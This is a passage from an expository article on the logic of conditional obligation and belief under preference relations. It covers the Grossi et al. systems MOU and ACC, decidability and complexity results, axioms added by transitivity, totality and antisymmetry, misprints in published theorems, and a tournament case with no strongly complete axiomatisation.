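Cut is sound because of the collective version of condition α. Suppose B(φ | ψ) and B(χ | φ ∧ ψ), and let Y be a minimal retentive set among the ψ-states. All members of Y are acceptable, so they satisfy φ. Removing the ψ-states that do not satisfy φ therefore takes nothing out of Y, and Y is still a minimal retentive set among those that remain, so its members satisfy χ. Shoham's rule also lets us draw conclusions from a smaller set that leaves out some of the best states. Leaving out paper caused the trouble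 with rock and scissors.

BASE plus Cut is ACC. MOU can derive Cut in two lines:

1. From B(χ | φ ∧ ψ), Shoham's rule gives B(φ → χ | ψ).
2. From B(φ → χ | ψ) and B(φ | ψ), K gives B(χ | ψ).

So MOU derives everything that ACC does. The converse fails because ACC is sound for acceptability and Shoham's rule is not.

Proving that ACC is complete is harder, because whether a state is acceptable depends on the paths through the states around it. Grossi and colleagues handle this by using endless ascending chains like the one in the number game. A chain with no links out of it contains no acceptable states, so they put every state of their model in such a chain and then add links out where they want acceptable states. For each formula ψ, they take the chains whose descriptions fit ψ and connect them by strict preferences, so that there is a path from any state in the group to any other. This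 makes the group a minimal retentive set among the ψ-states.

The same group should usually not be acceptable under a different condition χ. If some χ-state does not satisfy ψ, a strict preference leads from the group to a chain outside it, with no way back. If some members of the group do not satisfy χ, each of the others leads to a chain that no longer has its exit. Either way, nothing in the group is acceptable among the χ-states. In the remaining case, every χ-state satisfies ψ and the whole group satisfies χ. The group then stays acceptable, but this does no harm, because B(χ | ψ) holds. By Cut, whatever is true of all the best χ-states is therefore also true of all the best ψ-states, and hence of the group.

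Under acceptability, the formula ◇p ∧ B(⊥ | p) (there are p-states but no best one) can be true only in an infinite model, since every finite non-empty set has an acceptable member. It is true in the number game if p is true of every number. Under maximality, a cycle of three states is enough to make it true.

### What smoothness would add

Systems that assume smoothness have a further rule, *cautious monotony*:

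(B(φ | ψ) ∧ B(χ | ψ)) → B(χ | φ ∧ ψ)

For beliefs, this means that learning something you already believed never makes you give up a belief. MOU cannot derive it. The trio that avoided the money pump, a ≺ b ≺ c with a and c incomparable, shows why if we read the relation as plausibility to some agent. Only c is maximal, so she believes that c is the actual state and that b is not. If she then learns that b is indeed not the actual state, a becomes maximal along with c, because only b was more plausible than a. She therefore no longer believes that c is the actual state.

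The trio is also a counterexample for unmatchedness and acceptability, and for optimality if a and c are tied instead of incomparable. A cruder counterexample works for all four meanings. In the number game no choice is best, so it is vacuously true that all the best choices are at most ten and that they all satisfy ⊥. Cautious monotony would then imply that no choice is best among the numbers up to ten, but ten is best among them.

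Smoothness rules out both counterexamples. Assume B(φ | ψ) and B(χ | ψ), and let s be maximal among the states satisfying φ and ψ. If s were not maximal among the ψ-states, then by smoothness some maximal ψ-state t would be better than s. Since B(φ | ψ) holds, t would satisfy φ, which is impossible because no state satisfying both φ and ψ is better than s. So s is maximal among the ψ-states and therefore satisfies χ.

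Parent's system for reflexive, smooth relations, from *Maximality vs. optimality in dyadic deontic logic* (2013), applies to both maximality and optimality. It adds to E cautious monotony and the principle that whatever is obligatory under a possible condition is permitted under it. Someone who reasons with MOU instead gives up both principles.

Losing cautious monotony seems a real drawback when the relation stands for one person's beliefs. In the trio, only b kept a from being plausible, and the agent had already dismissed b. But it results from combining a relation like this one with maximality, and a logic for all relations has to allow for that combination.

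One can also keep more of the usual rules by changing what it means for a conclusion to follow. In Shoham's original account, a conclusion follows from premises if it is true in all their most preferred models, so everything follows when there are no most preferred models. Van de Putte and Straßer (2013), in *Preferential Semantics using Non-smooth Preference Relations*, studied eight alternative definitions. All eight agree with Shoham's when preferences are smooth and avoid some of its problems otherwise. Many of their attractive properties hold only if the preference relation is transitive, so van de Putte and Straßer also proposed a slight modification of each. Grossi and colleagues instead kept the ordinary definition, truth in all the best states, and accepted that fewer rules are sound.

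### Deciding what follows

With a complete set of rules, a computer can go through all possible derivations and eventually find one for any formula that has one. If a formula has none, the search never ends. A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, for any formula, whether it has a derivation. Grossi and colleagues left complexity for future work in 2020 and do not take it up in the 2022 article.

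For MOU, Parent proved in his 2021 survey that E is decidable. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, showed that deciding whether a formula is derivable in E is co-NP-complete, the same complexity class as deciding whether a propositional formula is always true. The difficult part was showing that any formula of length n that is not derivable in E is false in some model with at most around n² states, which is small enough to check quickly.

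Rozplokhas builds the small model from pieces of a larger one in which the formula is false under maximality. He keeps one state for each part of the formula that must be false. Above each of these he puts a few states that were better than it in the original model, one for each condition in the formula that some better state satisfied. To keep these added states from being best themselves, he puts above them a group with one state for every condition that any state satisfies, then adds two more copies of the group to form a cycle of three. Every state in the cycle is then worse than some state satisfying the same condition. A maximality model converts to the optimal or unmatched meaning without any new states, so the bound holds for all three. Rozplokhas also proved co-NP-completeness for the system with cautious monotony, so assuming smoothness does not change the complexity class.

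His results do not cover ACC, and no method that relies on finite preference models could, because ◇p ∧ B(⊥ | p) is true only in infinite ones. But ACC is still decidable, because we can work with choices instead of the ranking, as with the diner. Consider functions that select some (possibly none) of the members of each set, and require that selected members stay selected when only unselected ones are removed. All the axioms of ACC are true under every such function. If ACC cannot derive a formula, the formula is false under some such function on at most 2ᵏ states, where k is the number of formulas that occur in it, counting the formula itself. We get these states by taking the maximal consistent sets and keeping only the formulas that occur in the one we are testing. There are finitely many such functions on at most 2ᵏ states, so an algorithm can try them all. This method is very slow,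 and the exact complexity of ACC appears to be open.

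## What changes when preferences are transitive, total or free of ties

If we know that a preference relation is transitive, total or antisymmetric, we may be able to infer more from the same statements about what is best. The three constraints give eight combinations, including no constraints, and with four meanings of "best" there are 32 cases.

Some of these cases coincide, because each constraint makes maximality equivalent to one of the other meanings. There are four distinct meanings without constraints, three under any single constraint, two under any pair and one under all three, which gives 4 + 3×3 + 3×2 + 1 = 20 distinct cases. Grossi and colleagues give complete systems for 19 of them and prove that the other has none. Eight systems cover these 19 cases, because two meanings can select different states in the same model and still satisfy the same rules, as maximality and optimality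 do without constraints.

| Constraints | Maximal | Optimal | Unmatched | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MOU | MOU | MOU | ACC |
| Transitive | MOU | MOU+DM | MOU | MOU |
| Total | MOU | MOU | MOU+Un+WDM | ACC |
| Antisymmetric | MOU | MOU+Un+WDM | MOU | ACC |
| Transitive, total | MOU+DR+DM | MOU+DR+DM | MOU+Un+SP+DM | MOU+DR+DM |
| Transitive, antisymmetric | MOU | MOU+Un+DM | MOU | MOU |
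| Total, antisymmetric | MOU+Un+WDM | MOU+Un+WDM | MOU+Un+WDM | no system |
| All three | MOU+DR+Un+SP+DM | MOU+DR+Un+SP+DM | MOU+DR+Un+SP+DM | MOU+DR+Un+SP+DM |

Optimality on antisymmetric relations has the same system as unmatchedness on total relations, because swapping ties and incomparabilities turns one case into the other. The swap can break transitivity, so the optimal and unmatched columns can differ in the row for transitive relations.

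### The extra axioms

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Un (uniqueness) | P(φ \| ψ) → B(φ \| ψ) |
| DR (disjunctive rationality) | B(φ \| ψ ∨ χ) → (B(φ \| ψ) ∨ B(φ \| χ)) |
| DM (disjunctive monotonicity) | (P(χ \| φ) ∧ B(ψ \| φ ∨ χ)) → B(ψ \| χ) |
| WDM (weak disjunctive monotonicity) | (P(χ \| φ) ∧ P(φ \| χ) ∧ B(ψ \| φ ∨ χ)) → B(ψ \| χ) |
| SP (separation principle) | (B(¬φ \| φ ∨ ψ) ∧ P(χ \| φ) ∧ P(ξ \| ψ)) → P(ξ \| ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ¬χ)) |

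Un means that anything true of one best ψ-state is true of all of them. It holds when there can be at most one best ψ-state. This is the case for unmatched states if preferences are total, because two unmatched states would have to be incomparable, and for optimal states if preferences are antisymmetric, because two optimal states would have to be tied.

According to DR, if the maximal states satisfying ψ or χ all satisfy φ, then so do all the maximal ψ-states or all the maximal χ-states. DR can fail when some alternatives are incomparable. One shop sells a basic tent and a good stove, and another sells a good tent and a basic stove. Tents and stoves are incomparable. The maximal items in the two shops together are the good tent and the good stove, which are both good. But the first shop's maximal items include the basic tent, and the second shop's include the basic stove.

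If the relation is transitive and total, this cannot happen. Let s be a best ψ-state and t a best χ-state, both without φ. Totality makes one of them at least as good as the other, say s. By transitivity, s is then at least as good as every χ-state as well as every ψ-state. So s is one of the best states satisfying ψ or χ, and it does not satisfy φ.

DM and WDM both go from a weaker condition, φ ∨ χ, to a stronger one, χ. WDM requires the best φ-states to overlap with the χ-states, and the best χ-states to overlap with the φ-states. When "best" means unmatched and the relation is total, the best φ-state and the best χ-state must then be the same state. If they were different, totality would make one weakly preferred to the other, so the other would not be unmatched. A state that is unmatched among the φ-states and among the χ-states is unmatched among all of them, so it satisfies ψ.

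Ranking students by marks gives a simple example of SP. Ann alone has the top mark in her class, and Bob alone has the top mark in his. If Ann does not have the sole top mark across both classes, then Bob's mark is at least as high as hers, and so higher than anyone else's in her class. Bob would therefore have the sole top mark across both classes if Ann left the school. In the formula, φ and ψ stand for the two classes, χ is true only of Ann and ξ only of Bob.

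Grossi and colleagues see no philosophical reason to adopt SP as a principle and use it only because it is sound in the cases where they need it. That seems fair for beliefs and obligations, but SP is quite natural for sole winners under a marking scheme.

### Where transitivity makes a difference

DM is sound for optimality on transitive relations. Assume P(χ | φ) and B(ψ | φ ∨ χ), and let s be optimal among the χ-states. By the first assumption, some t that is optimal among the φ-states satisfies χ, so t ≼ s unless t is s. Every φ-state u other than t has u ≼ t, so by transitivity u ≼ s unless u is s. So s is at least as good as every other φ-state and every other χ-state, which makes it optimal among the states satisfying φ ∨ χ. By the second assumption, s satisfies ψ.

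The same axiom fails for maximality, as an example with three flats shows. Flat a is cheap and far from work, d is near and expensive, and c is as near as d but costs more. Then c ≺ d, a is incomparable to both, and the relation is transitive. Let φ and ψ be true of a and d, and χ of a and c.

- Both a and d are maximal among the φ-flats, and a satisfies χ, so P(χ | φ) is true.
- The maximal flats among all three are a and d, so B(ψ | φ ∨ χ) is true.
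- Both a and c are maximal among the χ-flats, and c does not satisfy ψ, so B(ψ | χ) is false.

The proof for optimality needed t ≼ s. Here t is a and s is c, and they are incomparable.

Transitivity adds nothing for maximality, which is more surprising because transitivity rules out cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, nothing is maximal overall, but each pair has a winner. No finite transitive ranking has this pattern, but some infinite ones do. One example consists of three endless ascending chains. The first starts with one paper state followed by scissors states, the second with one scissors state followed by rock states, and the third with one rock state followed by paper states. Each state is worse than all later states in its chain and incomparable to the states in the other chains.

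No state is maximal in this ranking. If we exclude scissors, the single paper state has nothing above it and becomes maximal. The single rock state still has its chain of paper above it, and no state in an endless chain is ever maximal. So paper is best among rock and paper, as in the original game, and the other pairs work the same way. Under maximality, any statement about rock, paper and scissors that is true of the cycle is also true of this transitive ranking. The general completeness proof also places endless chains above states that should not be best.

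An observer who hears only such statements therefore cannot tell whether the speaker's preferences form a cycle. Under optimality the observer can, because the cycle violates DM. Let φ be "hard" (rock or scissors), χ "not scissors" (rock or paper) and ψ the contradiction ⊥. Rock is the best hard option and is not scissors, so P(χ | φ) is true. None of the three is best overall, so B(⊥ | φ ∨ χ) is true. But paper is best among rock and paper, so B(⊥ | χ) is false.

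The result for maximality depends on allowing infinitely many states. Parent notes that in a finite model, acyclic preferences always leave something maximal, so whatever is obligatory under a possible condition is also permitted. Transitive preferences in a finite model are also smooth, which makes cautious monotony valid, so transitivity does affect the logic of choosing from a finite set.

DM is itself a new form of two older principles. One is *rational monotony*, (P(φ | χ) ∧ B(ψ | χ)) → B(ψ | φ ∧ χ), which means that learning something you considered possible never makes you give up a belief. It is sound for optimality on transitive relations, but MOU with rational monotony is still incomplete there. The missing principle is

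(P(φ | φ ∨ ψ) ∧ P(ψ | ψ ∨ χ)) → P(φ | φ ∨ χ)

If we read P(φ | φ ∨ ψ) as "φ is at least as good as ψ", the principle expresses transitivity for sentences instead of states. Lou Goble conjectured that the two principles together were enough for completeness. Parent shows that, given the rest of MOU, they are equivalent to DM, so Grossi and colleagues' completeness proof confirms the conjecture.

### Why the axioms do not add up

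Under maximality, neither transitivity nor totality alone adds anything to MOU, but together they add DR and DM. The axioms for a combination of properties therefore can't always be found by combining the axioms for each property, as they often can in ordinary modal logic.

We can meet each constraint separately by changing the model. To make a relation total, we can turn every incomparability into a tie without changing the maximal states. To make it transitive, we can use endless chains. But adding the ties may break transitivity. If flat a is tied with both c and d, then d ≼ a and a ≼ c, so transitivity would require d ≼ c, which is false because c ≺ d.

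In the unmatched column, transitivity alone adds nothing and totality alone adds Un and WDM. MOU+Un+WDM is incomplete when the relation is both transitive and total, because SP is then also valid. SP can fail when the relation is only total.

### Misprints in the published systems

The summary table in the 2022 article lists MOU+DR+DM for maximality, optimality and unmatchedness on total antisymmetric relations. This must be a misprint, because Corollaries 119 to 121 give MOU+Un+WDM, and rock-paper-scissors, a total antisymmetric relation, violates DM under all three meanings. Theorem 82, on unmatchedness and total relations, also has DM where it should have WDM, and the same cycle is a counterexample to the theorem as printed.

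Theorems 108 and 133 have the opposite mistake, naming WDM where the proofs use DM. This is harmless because the other axioms in those systems already imply DM. Suppose P(χ | φ) and B(ψ | φ ∨ χ) are true but B(ψ | χ) is false.

1. Un gives B(χ | φ) and B(¬ψ | χ).
2. Shoham's rule turns these into B(φ → χ | φ ∨ χ) and B(χ → ¬ψ | φ ∨ χ), so B(¬ψ | φ ∨ χ) holds.
3. Together with B(ψ | φ ∨ χ), this gives B(⊥ | φ ∨ χ).
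4. SP then gives P(¬ψ | χ ∨ (φ ∧ ¬χ)). Its condition is equivalent to φ ∨ χ, so this contradicts B(ψ | φ ∨ χ).

With DR in place of SP, step 3 leads to B(⊥ | φ) or B(⊥ | χ), and both are false. A similar argument derives SP from Un and DR. The system in the last row of the table is therefore longer than necessary, since MOU+Un+DR is enough.

### The case with no complete system

A total antisymmetric relation is a *tournament*: for any two distinct alternatives, one is strictly preferred to the other. A tournament cannot have two separate minimal retentive sets, because a member of one would be strictly preferred to a member of the other. So an alternative is acceptable exactly when we can reach it from every other alternative by repeatedly moving to something strictly better. Tournament theorists call the set of these alternatives the top cycle, which *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*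 (2008) also describes as a minimal retentive set.

Grossi and colleagues use an infinite set of premises about the basic sentences q, p₁, p₂, p₃, … to show that acceptability on tournaments has no sound and strongly complete system. We can read the states as decks in a card game, where each pᵢ is a type of deck the organisers might ban and q is another type.

- □(pᵢ → ¬pⱼ) for different i and j, and □(q → ¬pᵢ): no deck has two types.
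- P(⊤ | q): some q-deck is acceptable among the q-decks.
- P(pᵢ | ⊤): with no ban, some deck of type i is acceptable.
- P(q | ¬pᵢ): after a ban on type i, some q-deck is acceptable.
- B(¬pⱼ | ¬pᵢ) whenever j < i: after a ban on type i, no deck of a lower-numbered type is acceptable.

Any finite part of this list has a model. For the premises that mention no pᵢ beyond p₂, five decks are enough: a q-deck t, and decks 1 to 4 of the corresponding types. Among the numbered decks, each loses to the one numbered just below it, so 4 ≺ 3 ≺ 2 ≺ 1, and otherwise the higher number wins. Deck t beats decks 1, 2 and 3 and loses to deck 4.

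The cycle t ≺ 4 ≺ 3 ≺ 2 ≺ 1 ≺ t makes all five decks acceptable. If the organisers ban deck 2, deck 1 loses to every remaining deck, but t stays acceptable through the cycle t ≺ 4 ≺ 3 ≺ t. Deck 1 was worth playing only because it beat deck 2, just as Combo Warrior was worth playing only because it beat Control Warrior. If they ban deck 1 instead, t stays acceptable through t ≺ 4 ≺ 3 ≺ 2 ≺ t. A larger finite part of the list needs a longer chain of the same kind.

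No tournament satisfies the whole list. Suppose one did, and let T be the set of decks that have none of the types p₁, p₂, … and are acceptable after every single ban.

T is not empty. Let z be acceptable among the q-decks. After a ban on type i, some q-deck y is acceptable, so we can reach y from every other remaining deck. We can also reach z from y through q-decks, which no ban removes. So z is acceptable after every ban and belongs to T.

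No deck outside T beats a deck in T. Suppose x is in T and x ≺ y. Any available deck that beats an acceptable deck is also acceptable. If y had type i, it would still be available after a ban on type i + 1, and therefore acceptable, which contradicts B(¬pᵢ | ¬pᵢ₊₁). So y has none of the types p₁, p₂, …. It is therefore available and acceptable after every ban, so it belongs to T.

So if we start in T and keep moving to better decks, we never reach a deck of type pᵢ. But an acceptable deck must be reachable from every other deck, so no deck of type pᵢ is acceptable when nothing is banned. This contradicts P(pᵢ | ⊤).

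This argument does not apply to the finite model, because deck 4 beats t. The full list would require deck 4 to be unacceptable after a ban on type 5, but the finite part does not include that premise.

Since the full list has no model, it entails ⊥, but no finite part of it does. A finite proof can use only a finite part of the list, so no system of finite proofs is both sound and strongly complete here, however many axioms it has. If we drop either totality or antisymmetry, ACC is strongly complete, so the full list has a model.

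Grossi and colleagues leave open whether tournaments have a sound and weakly complete system, one that derives exactly the formulas true in all of them. The question appears to be still open. Such a system would have to go beyond ACC, because acceptability in tournaments satisfies rational monotony, which ACC cannot derive. The argument that z belongs to T also proves that rational monotony holds in tournaments, if we replace the q-decks with the states satisfying φ ∧ χ and the remaining decks with the χ-states. The three flats are a counterexample to rational monotony in ACC, since only a and d are acceptable when all three are available, but c becomes acceptable when only a and c are.

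### Weaker forms of transitivity

Economists have proposed several conditions weaker than transitivity. *Quasi-transitivity* requires only strict preference to be transitive, *acyclicity* forbids cycles of strict preferences, and *Suzumura consistency* forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. Parent shows that none of these changes the logic under maximality. Every transitive relation satisfies all three, and MOU is complete both for transitive relations and for relations in general, so it is also complete for each class in between. The same holds for the stronger systems that apply when all models must satisfy limitedness or smoothness.

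Parent also considers *strong maximality*, a notion from the philosopher Richard Bradley. A state is strongly maximal in a set if nothing in the set is strictly preferred to it or to any state connected to it by a chain of ties. This standard is stricter because if two options are equally good, either both should count as best or neither should.

In Parent's example, a traveller can go to Australia with a $100 bonus, or without it and with a visit to the dentist. The trips without the bonus form a series in which the pain increases by imperceptible steps until it is excruciating, and each trip is tied with the one before. The trip with the bonus is strictly better than the first trip in the series, but so different from the last that the traveller cannot compare them. The last trip is therefore maximal, and "the traveller ought to go with the bonus" is false. Under strong maximality the sentence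 is true, because ties connect the last trip to the first, which is strictly worse than the trip with the bonus.

This verdict depends on the last trip being incomparable to the one with the bonus. If the two were tied, the chain of ties would also connect the trip with the bonus to the first trip without it, and nothing would be strongly maximal. This can happen with only three alternatives, as with the flats if a is tied with both c and d. So strong maximality may leave no best option where ordinary maximality leaves one.

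The three weaker conditions make no difference under strong maximality either, but requiring preferences to form an *interval order* does. In an interval order, each alternative occupies a range on a scale, and one is strictly better than another only if its whole range is higher. Overlapping ranges count as ties, which suits a judge who cannot detect small differences. Formally, ≼ is reflexive, and if s ≼ t and u ≼ v, then s ≼ v or u ≼ t.

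Under maximality, interval orders add DR. They do not add DM, because replacing the incomparabilities between the flats with ties gives an interval order that still violates DM. Under strong maximality, interval orders add rational monotony.

These results rest on different assumptions from those in the table. Parent proves completeness for interval orders in finite models, or with limitedness as an explicit assumption. He proves only weak completeness for maximality and leaves strong completeness open. The table's results allow sets without a best member and concern strong completeness.

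### Further constraints

Parent leaves open what effect quasi-transitivity, acyclicity and Suzumura consistency have under optimality. In *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms* (2022), he also listed interval orders combined with these conditions as a topic for future work. His 2024 article shows that every interval order is total, quasi-transitive and acyclic, so only Suzumura consistency can restrict an interval order further. Adding it makes the relation transitive. If s ≼ t and t ≼ u held without s ≼ u, totality would give u ≺ s, and the three states would form a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids.

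Grossi and colleagues suggest studying well-foundedness, the requirement that there is always a best alternative. Because the axioms for separate constraints cannot simply be combined to cover those constraints together, well-foundedness would have to be studied separately in combination with each of the others, and every further constraint would double the number of combinations again.

Grossi, van der Hoek and Kuijer also propose *unique valuations*, which require any two different states to differ in the truth value of at least one basic sentence. This is reasonable exactly when the basic sentences record everything that matters to the ranking. It would exclude many of the models in their proofs, which contain several states with the same description. It would also exclude the endless chains of identical paper, rock and scissors states. If there were also only finitely many basic sentences,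 every model would be finite, so transitivity would add cautious monotony under maximality after all.
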